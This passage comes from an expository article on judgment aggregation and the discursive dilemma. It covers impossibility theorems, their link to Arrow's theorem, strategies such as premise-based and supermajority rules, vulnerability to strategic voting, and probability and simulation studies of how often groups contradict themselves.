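| Non-simple and even-number-negatable | Systematicity | Dictatorships and inverse dictatorships | Dietrich and List (2007) |
| Non-simple | Systematicity, monotonicity | Dictatorships | Nehring and Puppe |
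| Path-connected and even-number-negatable | Independence, unanimity preservation | Dictatorships | Dokow and Holzman |
| Path-connected | Independence, unanimity preservation, monotonicity | Dictatorships | Nehring and Puppe |

These results are exact for groups of three or more, meaning that if an agenda lacks the property in the first column, some other rule satisfies the conditions in the second. The table also shows that the weaker the conditions on the rule, the more closely connected the agenda's propositions must be before only dictatorships are left.

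### How the agenda produces a dictator

List sketches a proof of Dokow and Holzman's result that shows how the dictator arises. A set of members is a winning coalition for a proposition if the group accepts the proposition whenever exactly those members accept it. Because of independence, the winning coalitions for each proposition completely determine the rule.

Suppose r conditionally entails s, and some coalition wins for r. Let the coalition's members accept both r and s, let everyone else reject both, and let everyone in the group accept the helping propositions. The group accepts the helping propositions because its members are unanimous, and it accepts r because the coalition wins for r. To be consistent and complete, it must then accept s. But only the coalition accepts s, so the coalition wins for s too.

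On a path-connected agenda, one can move from any proposition to any other in this way, so the same coalitions win on every question. This is neutrality, which the theorem does not assume but which arises through the connections between the propositions.

The even-number property then ensures that a winning coalition still wins if more members join it. The contract case illustrates the decisive next step. Suppose that judges A and C form a winning coalition, and that B and C do too. A and C accept that there was a contract, and B and C accept that it was breached, so the court must find the defendant liable to be consistent. Only C accepts liability, so C alone must be a winning coalition. The same reasoning, applied to any minimally inconsistent set of three or more propositions, shows that the members common to any two winning coalitions also form a winning coalition. Majority voting fails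 this condition, because any two of three judges can win a vote but one judge cannot.

It follows that there is a smallest winning coalition, which every other winning coalition contains. Suppose it had more than one member, and pick one of them. That person cannot win alone, since the coalition would then not be the smallest. Because the group must accept either a proposition or its negation, everyone else together must then be a winning coalition. The members this coalition shares with the smallest one would also form a winning coalition, smaller than the smallest, which is impossible. So the smallest winning coalition has exactly one member. Any coalition that includes this person wins and any coalition without this person loses, so this person is a dictator.

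### Is independence to blame?

Voting separately only on basic propositions that are logically unconnected corrects the apparent mistake of voting separately on propositions that constrain one another, but it is not enough if the group also respects unanimity on everything else. Mongin published a theorem in 2008 showing that, on a certain class of agendas, only a dictatorship combines independence on the basic propositions with respect for unanimity on all propositions. The three legislators who want to protect a habitat for different reasons are a simple example of the conflict. Their reasons are logically independent, but separate votes on the reasons defeat a measure that all three support.

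Mongin concludes that unanimity preservation is partly responsible for the impossibility. The legislators all support the measure, but each rejects the other two's grounds for supporting it, and he calls such agreement spurious. This is a fair criticism of a condition that looks harmless. It is weaker when members vote on what to do and need no common reason, as is often the case for legislators, and stronger when the group must publish a justification, because no justification these legislators could publish would have majority support.

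### The relation to Arrow's theorem

Arrow's theorem concerns rankings, but one can treat a ranking as a set of judgements about which option is better. Condorcet's circular majorities then take a familiar form. Suppose that one voter ranks three options in the order x, y, z, another in the order y, z, x, and another in the order z, x, y:

| | x is better than y | y is better than z | z is better than x |
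|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 (x, y, z) | yes | yes | no |
| Voter 2 (y, z, x) | no | yes | yes |
| Voter 3 (z, x, y) | yes | no | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

The three propositions cannot all be true, because "better than" is transitive. The first two put x above y and y above z, so x must be above z, which rules out the third. Any two of the propositions can be true together, so the three form a minimally inconsistent set. Each voter rejects a different proposition, so each proposition is accepted by a majority. Transitivity plays the same role here as the law of contract does in the court example.

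An agenda of this kind is path-connected. "x is better than y" leads to its opposite in three steps. "x is better than y" entails "x is better than z", given that y is better than z. "x is better than z" entails "y is better than z", given that y is better than x. "y is better than z" entails "y is better than x", given that z is better than x. The agenda is also even-number-negatable, so Dokow and Holzman's theorem applies to it. Independence becomes Arrow's requirement that the group's ranking of two options depend only on how members rank those two. Unanimity preservation becomes his requirement that the group prefer one option to another if all its members do. The conclusion that only dictatorships satisfy the conditions is Arrow's theorem for rankings without ties. With more work, Dokow and Holzman also obtained the version that allows members to be indifferent between options.

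Neither the 2002 theorem nor Arrow's implies the other. List and Pettit observe that their theorem assumes anonymity, which is stronger than the absence of a dictator, and systematicity, which is stronger than Arrow's independence, but that it needs no unanimity condition. They also proved a version for rankings without ties, using nearly the same profile as in the original proof. This version shows that even rules that ignore unanimous preferences cannot meet the other conditions.

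Translating in the opposite direction, from judgements to rankings, does not work as well. One could treat each complete judgement set as an option and each member's own set as that member's favourite. But this does not settle how a member ranks the remaining sets, and the result can depend on it. Suppose that the judges in the contract case rank the possible findings like this, from best to worst:

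| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | contract, no breach | no contract, breach | contract, breach | no contract, no breach |
| Judge B | no contract, breach | contract, breach | contract, no breach | no contract, no breach |
| Judge C | contract, breach | no contract, breach | contract, no breach | no contract, no breach |

The judges' favourites are their findings in the original case, so voting on each question still produces a contradiction. But there is no circular majority. Judge B's view, that there was a breach but no valid contract, beats each alternative in a head-to-head vote. A group can therefore face a discursive dilemma without facing Condorcet's paradox. List and Pettit also give rankings that produce Condorcet's paradox without a discursive dilemma.

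### Estimates instead of yes or no

Forcing people to answer yes or no throws away information, and one might suspect that this is the source of the trouble. In their 2026 paper, Dietrich and List show that the problem survives when the answers are numbers. These are the individual estimates behind their example of three experts forecasting a country's economy:

| | Output per worker (€) | Workers | GDP (€) |
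|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116,000 | 25 million | 2,900 billion |
| Expert 2 | 87,000 | 39 million | 3,393 billion |
| Expert 3 | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,756 billion |
| Median | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,900 billion |

The first two medians are both expert 3's answers, and they multiply to 2,756 billion, which is the lowest estimate of GDP and not the median. Expert 1 gives fewer workers than expert 3 but a higher output per worker, and expert 2 does the reverse. In both cases the higher figure more than makes up for the lower one, so their estimates of GDP are higher than expert 3's. The median answers therefore come from different people, just as the majorities did in the contract case.

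Dietrich and List's theorem covers every problem in which three or more answers can conflict although any smaller selection of them is compatible. The three medians are an example, since any two of them could be correct together. For such problems, no aggregation rule satisfies all of these conditions:

- *Universality*: the rule accepts every profile of consistent answers.
- *Collective rationality*: the group's answers are always consistent.
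- *Anonymity*: swapping members' answers does not change the result.
- *Pairwise neutrality*: suppose that the group divides into two camps, each united behind one full set of answers, and one camp's answers win. If the camps exchanged answers, the same camp would still win.
- *Issuewise independence*: the group's answer on each issue depends only on members' answers on that issue.
- *Reinforcement monotonicity*: if a member switches to the group's full set of answers, the group's answers stay the same.

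For groups with an odd number of members, the median satisfies all of them except collective rationality, just as majority voting does for yes-or-no questions. Averaging also violates reinforcement monotonicity. If four people estimate a quantity at 10, 10, 20 and 20, the average is 15. If someone who said 10 then adopts the group's estimate of 15, the average rises to 16.25.

Dietrich and List regard issuewise independence and reinforcement monotonicity as the conditions most open to challenge. An expert's views on productivity and employment are relevant to GDP, and it seems harsh to exclude averaging because of its behaviour in cases like the one above. They defend both conditions on the grounds that a rule must satisfy them if it accepts all profiles and no member can manipulate it by giving false answers. This is a good reason to impose the conditions when panel members have a stake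 in the result, but not when they are forecasters who only want to be right.

The choice of condition matters, because averaging works for some problems. If the experts were estimating exports, domestic sales and total sales, their average estimates would always add up, since averaging preserves sums. Averaging also works for probabilities. List points out in his review that the average of several coherent assignments of probability is coherent, and that averaging satisfies the counterparts of universal domain, anonymity and systematicity. A group that needs only probabilities and accepts averaging can therefore avoid the impossibility, but a court or a committee that must say yes or no cannot avoid it in this way. Averaging also fails for quantities that members must multiply, like those in the GDP example.

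Changing the kind of proposition does not reliably avoid the impossibility either. In *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments*, Nagai and Ono (2026) consider groups that judge only what must or may be true, not what is true. They build agendas from a single basic proposition by repeatedly applying operators such as "necessarily", and show that these agendas can be connected tightly enough to force a dictatorship. The result assumes that the aggregation rule respects unanimity and treats acceptance and rejection symmetrically.

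### What the theorem does not rule out

The theorem shows that no anonymous and systematic rule gives a complete and consistent result for every profile. Such a rule may still do so for most profiles, including the one that a particular group has. With three members and the promotions committee's agenda, majority voting produces an inconsistent result only if one member accepts both criteria, another accepts only the first and the third accepts only the second. There are six ways to assign these positions to three people, so majority voting fails in six of the 64 profiles and gives a complete and consistent result in the other 58. These figures are not probabilities, because real members' opinions are not spread evenly over the possible profiles. Colleagues who share training and evidence may rarely divide in this way, while a committee set up to represent opposed interests may do so regularly.

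The theorem applies only to rules that turn fixed votes into a result. Groups may still reason well by other means, such as a discussion in which members notice a contradiction and change their minds, or a procedure that settles some questions by inference from others. List and Pettit warn against reading their theorem or Arrow's as a proof that democratic decision-making of a certain kind is impossible. They see both as guides to when groups can reach collective decisions successfully, and to how much one can expect from a mechanical procedure.

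However, a group that has always been consistent may still contradict itself later. A hiring panel may have voted on every criterion for ten years without contradicting itself because its members saw candidates similarly. If a new member joins who sees them differently, the panel may contradict itself at its next meeting, even though its rule has not changed and no member has reasoned badly.

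## What a group can give up to stay consistent

No voting rule can meet every condition of the theorem, so a group that wants to be sure of consistent judgements has to drop a condition. List and Pettit consider how a group could operate without each condition in turn. They describe the resulting procedures as ways of "collectivising reason", Pettit's phrase for enforcing consistency on the group's judgements as well as each member's. Every procedure has a drawback, usually that the group may overrule a majority of its members or leave a question unanswered.

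### Members whose views line up

Universal domain requires a rule to work for any combination of rational opinions. A group can give up this requirement if its members' opinions form a suitable pattern. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List 2002) describes one such pattern, called unidimensional alignment. Members are aligned if they can stand in a line so that, on each proposition, everyone who accepts it is on one side of everyone who rejects it. The order must be the same for every proposition, but the point that separates acceptance from rejection can differ.

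List and Pettit illustrate this with five people, who could be a promotions committee judging whether a candidate has enough experience (p), works well with colleagues (q), and meets both criteria:

| | Person 3 | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 5 | Person 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| q | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| p and q | no | no | no | no | no |
| not-"p and q" | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

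The committee accepts p by three votes to two, rejects q by three votes to two, and unanimously rejects "p and q". These are the judgements of person 2, who stands in the middle.

The same thing happens in any aligned group with an odd number of members. If the middle person accepts a proposition, everyone who rejects it must be on one side, so everyone on the other side accepts it. Together with the middle person, they form a majority. By the same reasoning, a majority rejects whatever the middle person rejects. The group's judgement set is therefore the same as the middle person's, and it is consistent because that person's judgements are consistent. The middle person is not a dictator, because someone else may be in the middle once members change their minds.

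If the group has an even number of members, it accepts whatever the two people in the middle agree on, and leaves a question open only if the vote on it is tied. List also proves that majority voting is the only anonymous and systematic rule that gives aligned groups consistent and deductively closed judgements and answers every question that isn't tied.

The judges in the contract case cannot form such a line. Only judge B denies that there was a valid contract, only judge A denies the breach, and only judge C finds the defendant liable. Anyone who is alone on a question has to stand at one end of the line, and only two of the three judges can do so.

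Aligned members can still disagree, as Persons 3 and 4 do about both of the candidate's qualities. List suggests that people will be aligned if their disagreements all reflect one dimension, such as how liberal or conservative they are, and if each proposition has a threshold on that dimension where people stop accepting it. Members can even be ordered differently on different topics, provided that the topics share no basic propositions.

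A group can also be consistent without being aligned. In the court of five, three judges accept both premises and the other two each deny a different one. These judges can't be lined up in the way alignment requires, because the two dissenters would have to stand at opposite ends of the line for the premises but next to each other for liability.

Alignment in this sense is a fact about members' opinions, whereas the other strategies are meant to provide a procedure that keeps a group consistent whatever its members think. A group can do little to produce alignment except select members for their outlook or hope that discussion aligns their views, and whether it does is an empirical question.

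### Letting someone decide

A group drops anonymity when it gives someone special authority. In the extreme case, it adopts one person's judgement set regardless of what the other members think. List and Pettit consider it more realistic for an officer to step in only when the votes conflict, perhaps with a right of appeal if enough members object. They see something like this in companies, where directors have implicit authority to keep the company from contradicting itself, whatever its members think, although shareholders can revolt.

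Giving some members more votes than others does not solve the problem. If the three judges in the contract case have unequal votes but each has less than half of the total, any two still outvote the third, and the court contradicts itself as before. If one judge has more than half, that judge decides everything. This is an instance of Pauly and van Hees's result that dropping anonymity while keeping systematicity leaves only dictatorships.

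An officer who resolves conflicts has considerable power, because there is usually more than one way to restore consistency. When the workers' votes conflict, a manager could order the pay sacrifice or declare that the guard would not work, and either decision would make the workers' collective judgements consistent. Giving this authority to a committee does not help much, since the committee's majority judgements can also be inconsistent.

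### Putting some questions first

A group that drops systematicity can vote on some propositions and derive the rest. In List and Pettit's general version, the group chooses propositions that are logically independent, so that every combination of yes and no answers to them is possible. It votes on each by majority, with some way of breaking ties, and then accepts everything that follows. Its judgements are consistent for every profile, and all members have equal power. The premise-based procedure is the clearest example, and a court works this way when it makes a finding on each element of a claim and then applies the law to its findings. A group that takes its questions one after another and treats earlier decisions as premises for later ones also works this way.

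The difficulty is deciding which propositions come first. List and Pettit point out that more than one set of propositions can qualify as premises, and that nothing else about a proposition marks it as one. Suppose a town council must judge whether to fund a library, a bridge and a park, and whether it would be wrong to fund all three. One councillor assesses each project on its merits, approves of them all, and concludes that it would be right to fund all three. Another is certain that the town cannot afford all three and concludes that at least one must be dropped. They agree about how the propositions are connected, but the first councillor starts from the judgements on individual projects and the second from the judgement on funding all three.

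Which questions a group votes on can determine the outcome. If the hospital board votes on whether it has a duty of care and on whether to fund health cover, it accepts the duty, rejects the funding, and has to infer that the duty does not require health cover. If it votes instead on whether it has the duty and on what the duty requires, it has to fund the cover.

Dietrich and List find the same difficulty with numerical estimates. A panel forecasting GDP can reasonably estimate output per worker and the number of workers, then multiply them. But in a complex system such as the climate or a whole economy, the variables affect one another, and there may be no clear criterion for which to estimate first. The priority strategy therefore suits courts, whose legal doctrine already identifies the premises, better than a party writing its own programme, where members who want different outcomes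 have a reason to argue about what counts as a premise.

### Leaving questions open

A group can give up completeness, leaving some questions unanswered, by requiring more than a simple majority. If it accepts only what every member accepts, its judgements cannot conflict, because each member is consistent. But List and Pettit think that few groups could leave these questions unanswered without harm, and that most would be unable to get anything done.

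A lower threshold is enough when there are few questions. A group that votes on k questions will reach consistent judgements if it accepts a proposition only when more than (k − 1)/k of its members do. Suppose it accepts one proposition on each question. Fewer than 1/k of the members reject each of the k propositions, so even if no member rejects more than one, those who reject any make up less than the whole group. At least one member therefore accepts all the propositions, and they must be consistent because that member's judgements are.

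With three questions, a proposition needs more than two thirds of the votes. In the contract case, each majority is exactly two thirds, so the court endorses no findings and no verdict. A real court would need a default, such as ruling against the plaintiff unless it accepts the claim, but a default treats "liable" and "not liable" differently and so gives up neutrality.

The workers do better. They have four questions, so a proposition needs more than three quarters of the votes, which in a group of three means all three. They unanimously accept only that they should not make the pay sacrifice. They can act on that judgement while leaving open whether the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss is bearable.

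The threshold can be lower if the questions are only loosely connected. According to List, k need only be the size of the largest minimally inconsistent set on the agenda. A body with fifty questions can therefore use a threshold just above two thirds if no such set has more than three propositions. List suggests that this approach might suit bodies that usually seek consensus, and names the UN Security Council and the EU's Council of Ministers. The approach risks stalemate, because a small minority can block any judgement.

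A supermajority rule can also leave a group unable to draw obvious conclusions. Suppose four members of a group of ten accept both p and q, three accept only p and three accept only q. Seven members accept p and seven accept q, which is more than two thirds, but only four accept "p and q". The group therefore accepts p and accepts q but takes no position on whether both are true. It could accept whatever follows from its judgements, but it would then accept "p and q" with four votes while requiring seven for p, which violates systematicity.

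No rule avoids this drawback on closely connected agendas without becoming very demanding or unequal. List's review describes results by the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors and others on rules that may leave questions open but must be consistent and deductively closed. If such a rule also satisfies independence and unanimity preservation, it must be an oligarchy, meaning the group accepts exactly the propositions that every member of some fixed subgroup accepts. If all members have equal power, that subgroup is the whole group, and the rule is unanimity again.

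A group can also take questions off its agenda, as it does under the conclusion-based procedure. In his article on public reason, List gives the example of citizens who agree that people have inalienable rights but disagree about where those rights come from. A state that adopted an official view of their source could alienate citizens who support the same rights for other reasons, with no clear benefit to the state. Removing a question works as long as nobody is entitled to an explanation or likely to need one to settle the next case.

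### Accepting a contradiction

The last two of List and Pettit's strategies are to give up consistency or to give up deductive closure. If the court in the contract case accepted every majority judgement and everything that follows from those judgements, it would hold that the defendant is both liable and not liable. If it accepted the majority judgements but not what follows from them, it would hold that the defendant is not liable even though its other findings imply liability. List and Pettit reject both strategies because it is hard to see how such judgements could guide action.

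List and Pettit's argument is stronger for groups that must act on their judgements than for groups that only publish them. Bright, Dang and Heesen (2018), in *A Role for Judgment Aggregation in Coauthoring Scientific Papers*, distinguish what scientists should write in a joint paper from what they believe as a group, and defend majority voting on each proposition in the paper. Their proposal carries some risk that a paper will contradict itself. That risk may be tolerable when other scientists will examine each claim separately, but much less so when a government wants to base a policy on all the claims together.

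### The closest consistent judgements

A group can also adopt the consistent judgement set that differs least from its members' own. Under a distance-based rule, the group counts the questions on which each consistent set disagrees with each member, adds up the counts, and chooses the set with the lowest total. These rules drop independence, because the votes on one question can affect the result on another. They came to the field from computer science, where researchers had studied how to merge conflicting bodies of information.

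The calculation for the contract case is as follows:

| Possible findings | Differences from judge A | From judge B | From judge C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract, breach, liable | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Contract, no breach, not liable | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| No contract, breach, not liable | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| No contract, no breach, not liable | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The three judges' own sets of findings tie for the lowest total. The calculation rules out only the findings that no judge holds, so the court still needs a way to break the tie before it can decide whether the defendant is liable.

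The method is more helpful for the workers. Accepting all three premises and the sacrifice has a total of 6, because it overrules one worker on each premise and all three on the sacrifice. Each worker's own judgement set has a total of 4, so there is again a three-way tie, but all the tied sets reject the sacrifice. The workers therefore know that they will keep their pay rise, but not which premise to give up.

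Slavkovik (2016), in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, calls the best-known rule of this kind the median rule, and calculates it in another way. She counts how many members support each judgement in a possible set and looks for the consistent set with the most support in total. One of her examples has 17 members. Leaving out a fifth proposition that is unconnected to the others, their votes are:

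| Members | p and r | p and s | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 7 | no | no | yes | no |
| Yes votes | 10 | 10 | 13 | 6 |

Majorities accept the first three propositions and reject "p and q". These judgements are inconsistent, because "p and r" entails p, which together with q entails "p and q". Of the consistent options, accepting all four propositions has the most support, with 10 + 10 + 13 + 6 = 39 votes. Accepting only q comes second, with 7 + 7 + 13 + 11 = 38. The group therefore accepts "p and q", although 11 of the 17 members reject it.

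This result depends on what else is on the agenda. If the group never votes on "p and s", accepting the three remaining propositions gets 29 votes and accepting only q gets 31, so the group rejects "p and q". The members' opinions haven't changed, but "p and r" and "p and s" both depend on p, so having both on the agenda gives p extra weight. Someone who wants the group to accept p could therefore propose more votes on questions that presuppose it.

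Institutions that use a distance-based rule are hard to find. Slavkovik wrote her notes for designers of software agents that have to coordinate, and she observes that people generally prefer to talk until they reach a consensus. The calculations also become very demanding as the number of questions grows.

### Medians and grades

Dietrich and List use the term "median rule" differently from Slavkovik. Their rule takes the median answer to each question separately. For a yes-or-no question, the median answer is the majority's, so the rule includes majority voting as a special case and can produce the same contradictions. They still conclude that it performs reasonably well overall.

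Their main example is an experiment that the statistician Francis Galton reported in 1907. About 800 people at an English agricultural fair estimated the weight of an ox. The median estimate was 1,207 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. A few absurd guesses could have changed the average a lot but would hardly have affected the median. People also couldn't have pulled the median towards their own estimates by exaggerating. Someone who thought the ox weighed 1,300 pounds was already above the median and would have had no more influence by writing 2,000.

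Dietrich and List also prove that the median becomes more likely to be exactly right as a group grows, if members judge independently, are equally reliable, and are each more likely than not to avoid overestimating and more likely than not to avoid underestimating. In a very large group, the median would then almost certainly be right on every question, and since the true answers are consistent with one another, contradictions would become rare. But they call these assumptions very unrealistic. People often share evidence, which can mislead them all at once. Under weaker assumptions that allow for this, larger groups are still at least as reliable as smaller ones, but their reliability typically stays below some limit short of certainty.

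Dietrich and List suggest that a group can guarantee consistency by using the median only when its members' estimates are aligned, or by using it only for the premises. On the second approach, the panel forecasting GDP would multiply its medians for the two premises and report the result, although two of its three experts expected a higher figure.

In *Beyond Numbers*, Boyer-Kassem (2026) wants groups to collect more information from each member than a yes or a no. Members grade every proposition on a common scale, such as excellent, good, fair and poor. The group gives each proposition its median grade and endorses the proposition with the best median, using a further procedure to break ties. The mathematicians Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki developed this method, called majority judgment, for elections and competitions. Boyer-Kassem argues that scientific committees should use it, including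 the majority-voting committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency.

Boyer-Kassem's case against counting votes begins with three scientists who compare two hypotheses. Alice grades hypothesis A fair and hypothesis B good. Bob grades A poor and B fair. Carmen grades A excellent and B poor. B wins a vote by two to one. But A's three grades are excellent, fair and poor, while B's are good, fair and poor, so A has the better set of grades. Boyer-Kassem thinks the group should judge the hypotheses by these grades, and that it loses information if each scientist first reduces them to a single vote.

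This is a good argument for asking experts how strongly the evidence supports each hypothesis. But Boyer-Kassem restricts it to rival answers to a single question and sets logically connected propositions aside. Applying his method to them would not remove the discursive dilemma. If the judges in the contract case could give only two grades, "true" and "false", each proposition's median grade would be the majority's judgement, and the court would contradict itself again.

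### Misreporting one's judgements

The premise-based procedure gives members a reason to vote insincerely. If the three workers vote sincerely on the premises, they have to make a pay sacrifice that none of them wants. Worker A believes the danger is serious, but can block the sacrifice by voting that it is not. The workers then reject that premise by two votes to one, and the sacrifice fails. Workers B and C could each do the same by voting against a premise they accept. If the workers voted only on the sacrifice, none of them would have anything to gain by lying.

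Dietrich and List proved in 2007 that, among rules that accept every profile, the ones nobody can manipulate are exactly those that satisfy independence and monotonicity. A member can manipulate a rule if submitting a false judgement set would change the group's judgement on some proposition to match the member's own. Under a rule that satisfies both conditions, votes on other questions cannot affect the result on p, and a vote for p can never stop the group from accepting p. A member who wants the group to accept p can therefore do no better than to vote for it.

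Supermajority rules pass this test, as does majority voting on every question. The premise-based procedure fails it, although Dietrich and List note that nobody can manipulate the results on the premises. A worker who cares only about whether the group is right about the danger has no reason to misreport their view of it.

Distance-based rules fail too. In the contract case, judge A could pretend to believe there was neither a valid contract nor a breach. The total for "no contract, breach, not liable" would fall to 3, and the total for finding the defendant liable would rise to 5. Judge A, who thinks the defendant is not liable, would turn a tie into a clear decision for the defendant.

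This gives independence a practical justification that it otherwise seems to lack. But when the questions on an agenda are closely connected, a group that insists on independence, respect for unanimity, and complete and consistent judgements must have a dictator. List therefore sees a trade-off between avoiding dictatorship and avoiding manipulation. A supermajority rule avoids both by leaving questions undecided.

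Members who have an opportunity to manipulate the result may not take it, since they have to know roughly how the others will vote and may care about telling the truth as well as about the outcome. But if they do, the damage can outlast the vote. If worker A blocks the pay sacrifice by denying the danger, the workers have officially judged that the risk of electrocution is not serious, although two of the three believe that it is. That judgement will still be on record when they next decide about safety.

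## How often groups meet the problem

Every remedy requires a group to give something up, so it matters how often the group would contradict itself without one. On the promotions committee's agenda, majority voting produces an inconsistent result for six of the 64 profiles that three members can form. If each member is equally likely to hold any of the four consistent judgement sets, independently of the others, all 64 profiles are equally likely. The committee then has a 9.4 per cent chance of contradicting itself over one candidate, and a 63 per cent chance of doing so at least once over ten unrelated candidates.

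Larger groups are more likely to reach inconsistent majority judgements. List (2002), in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, calculated a chance of 21.6 per cent for 11 members and 24.9 per cent for 31, and the figure approaches 25 per cent as the group grows. In a very large group, only about a quarter of the members accept both p and q, so a majority almost certainly rejects "p and q". But p and q each have an even chance of winning a majority, so both win about a quarter of the time.

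Researchers call this assumption about opinions an impartial culture. It is a neutral starting point and does not describe any real group. In his article on public reason, List also considers an observer who does not know how likely each judgement set is and treats every possible assignment of probabilities as equally plausible. For this observer, the expected frequency of the problem in a large group is 12.5 per cent. Condorcet's circular majorities among three options have a frequency of about 8.8 per cent under an impartial culture and about 6.75 per cent for the observer. List concludes that the discursive dilemma should be taken as seriously as Condorcet's paradox, though he adds that the figures do not prove it is common in practice.

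### How opinions are distributed

Small departures from an impartial culture can change the result completely. Suppose each member has a 40 per cent chance of accepting both p and q, 25 per cent of accepting only p, 25 per cent of accepting only q and 10 per cent of accepting neither. In a large group, about 65 per cent will accept p and about the same share will accept q, but only about 40 per cent will accept both, so the group will almost certainly contradict itself. If the chance of accepting both is 60 per cent instead, a large group will almost certainly accept p, q and "p and q", which is consistent.

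List's calculations show how the risk changes with the size of the group:

| Chance of accepting both / only p / only q / neither (%) | 3 members | 11 members | 101 members | 1,001 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 9.4% | 21.6% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 26 / 25 / 25 / 24 | 9.8% | 23.7% | 33.6% | 54.3% |
| 30 / 25 / 25 / 20 | 11.3% | 32.1% | 71.1% | 99.9% |
| 55 / 20 / 20 / 5 | 13.2% | 29.9% | 15.6% | 0.1% |

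List's general result, published in 2005 in *The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions*, covers all such cases except exact ties. If each member has a better than even chance of accepting p and a better than even chance of accepting q, but a less than even chance of accepting both, the probability of an inconsistency approaches 1 as the group grows. If any of these three conditions is reversed, the probability approaches 0.

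Most courts and committees are too small for these limits to be a good guide. With three members, the chance of inconsistent majority judgements in this model is six times the product of the probabilities that a member accepts both propositions, only p, and only q. For the 40-25-25-10 distribution, this is 15 per cent. The chance peaks at about 22 per cent, when those three judgement sets are equally likely and nobody rejects both propositions, and is zero only if at least one of the three never occurs.

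For large electorates, List cites a study by Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker of a 1990 referendum in California. Voters decided three related propositions on the environment, accepting two and rejecting one. Fewer than 6 per cent of the sampled voters had supported that combination. The results were still consistent, because voters were not asked about the combination as a whole. If they had been, they would presumably have rejected it, and the results would then have been inconsistent.

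### When members are fairly reliable

Moderate competence among members can make the problem worse. Suppose p and q are both true, and each member has a 60 per cent chance of judging each of them correctly. If these chances are independent, each member has only a 36 per cent chance of accepting both. A large group deciding by majority vote will then almost certainly accept p and accept q but reject "p and q".

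The danger disappears in large groups once members are more than about 71 per cent reliable on each premise, because the chance of being right about both is then above one half. It also disappears if at least one premise is false and members are better than chance, since a majority will reject the false premise. With more true premises, members have to be more reliable. List's formula gives a threshold of 79 per cent for three, 84 per cent for four and 93 per cent for ten. The rising threshold lends some support to Pettit's view that a group which keeps judging connected questions will find dilemmas hard to avoid.

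By contrast, the circular majorities of Condorcet's paradox become very unlikely in a large electorate if voters are even slightly more likely to favour the best option than any other. This difference depends on List's assumption that a member who is right about one premise is no more likely to be right about another. If the same members are always right about both premises, the group's judgements on p, q and "p and q" never conflict. Colleagues who share training and evidence are probably somewhere between these extremes, in which case the risk of conflict is lower than the formula gives.

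The two procedures reach different verdicts only when the votes conflict, so the choice between them matters more when conflict is more frequent. *Democracy and Argument* and *Democratic Answers to Complex Questions* (2006), both by the philosophers Bovens and Rabinowicz, ask which procedure is more likely to give the right answer. In their main example, a candidate deserves tenure only if she is good at both teaching and research. The premise-based procedure is always better at reaching the right answer for the right reasons. If only the answer matters, it is still usually better, but the conclusion-based procedure can do better when the committee is small, its members are not very reliable and few candidates deserve tenure.

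If members are 60 per cent reliable and each premise has an even chance of being true, a committee of three in Bovens and Rabinowicz's model is right about 73 per cent of the time when it votes on the conclusion and 71 per cent when it votes on the premises. With 101 members, the figures are 75 and 98 per cent. The large committee that votes on the conclusion turns down almost everyone, so it is right 75 per cent of the time only because three quarters of candidates do not deserve tenure.

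### Simulations

Formulas like List's cover only a few simple agendas. For more complicated ones, researchers have simulated groups and counted the inconsistencies. Gieske, van der Pol and Endriss, in *Empirical Evaluation of Collective Rationality for Quota Rules in Judgment Aggregation*, assigned each simulated group a correct set of answers, which its members reproduced with random errors. The simulation redrew any member's answers that broke the group's logical rule, so every member was consistent. The group accepted each proposition that reached a fixed quota of votes.

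In one test, ten members voted on four proposals, and each had to accept at least one. The group is then guaranteed to accept at least one if a proposal needs no more than three votes to pass. In 50,000 simulated votes, the group almost always did so even when a proposal needed five votes, including when members' opinions were random. With higher quotas, the group rejected all four proposals more often. Groups obeyed logical rules most often when each rule mixed acceptances and rejections, as in "if it is warm and busy, switch on the air conditioning".

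Gieske and colleagues find this encouraging because they expect real rules to be mixed in this way. But the agenda in the contract case also has a mixed rule, and majority voting still fails on it a quarter of the time in large groups with random opinions. A group therefore cannot infer from these averages that majority voting will rarely fail on its own agenda.

Felix Kopecky and Gregor Betz studied more realistic networks of reasons in *Belief aggregation on argument maps in diverse and polarised groups*, a summary of their 2025 article. An argument map is a diagram of which claims support or count against others. Kopecky and Betz generated thousands of maps and groups of 51 simulated members, each of whom took a position on every claim. No member could accept an argument's premises and reject its conclusion. They then checked whether each group's majority judgements were consistent.

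Kopecky and Betz measured a group's diversity as the chance that two randomly chosen members hold different views. In 1,960 samples, groups that scored below 0.5 were rarely inconsistent, while highly diverse groups were much more likely to be. In diverse groups, denser argument maps, whose arguments more tightly restrict which positions fit together, produced more inconsistencies.

A further 2,054 samples varied polarisation, which Kopecky and Betz measured by how widely members' opinions were dispersed. Moderately polarised groups were rarely consistent on maps of low or medium density, and somewhat more often on denser maps. The most polarised groups were mostly consistent, probably because such a group consists of two camps that each agree internally. The larger camp then wins every vote, and the group adopts that camp's consistent position.

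Kopecky and Betz conclude that making expert panels more diverse carries an underappreciated risk of inconsistent advice. That is true of panels that vote on every claim, but it is a weak reason to prefer like-minded experts, who can be consistent and still wrong. A diverse panel can avoid the inconsistency by voting only on the premises and deriving its conclusion from them.

Inconsistency is much rarer when members may leave questions open. Wenmackers, Vanpoucke and Douven (2012), in *Probability of Inconsistencies in Theory Revision*, modelled people who revise their opinions by averaging those of others who think similarly. Each person keeps a list of the ways the world might be, and becomes inconsistent only by ruling out all of them. The chance of this after one round was always below 2 per cent, and it fell as the community or the number of issues grew. With two basic questions, only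 one of the 16 possible lists is empty, and with three questions only one of 256 is. The model suits experts who revise their forecasts after hearing what others think. A court that has to answer every question cannot reduce its risk of inconsistency by leaving some open.

### Rules that rarely fail

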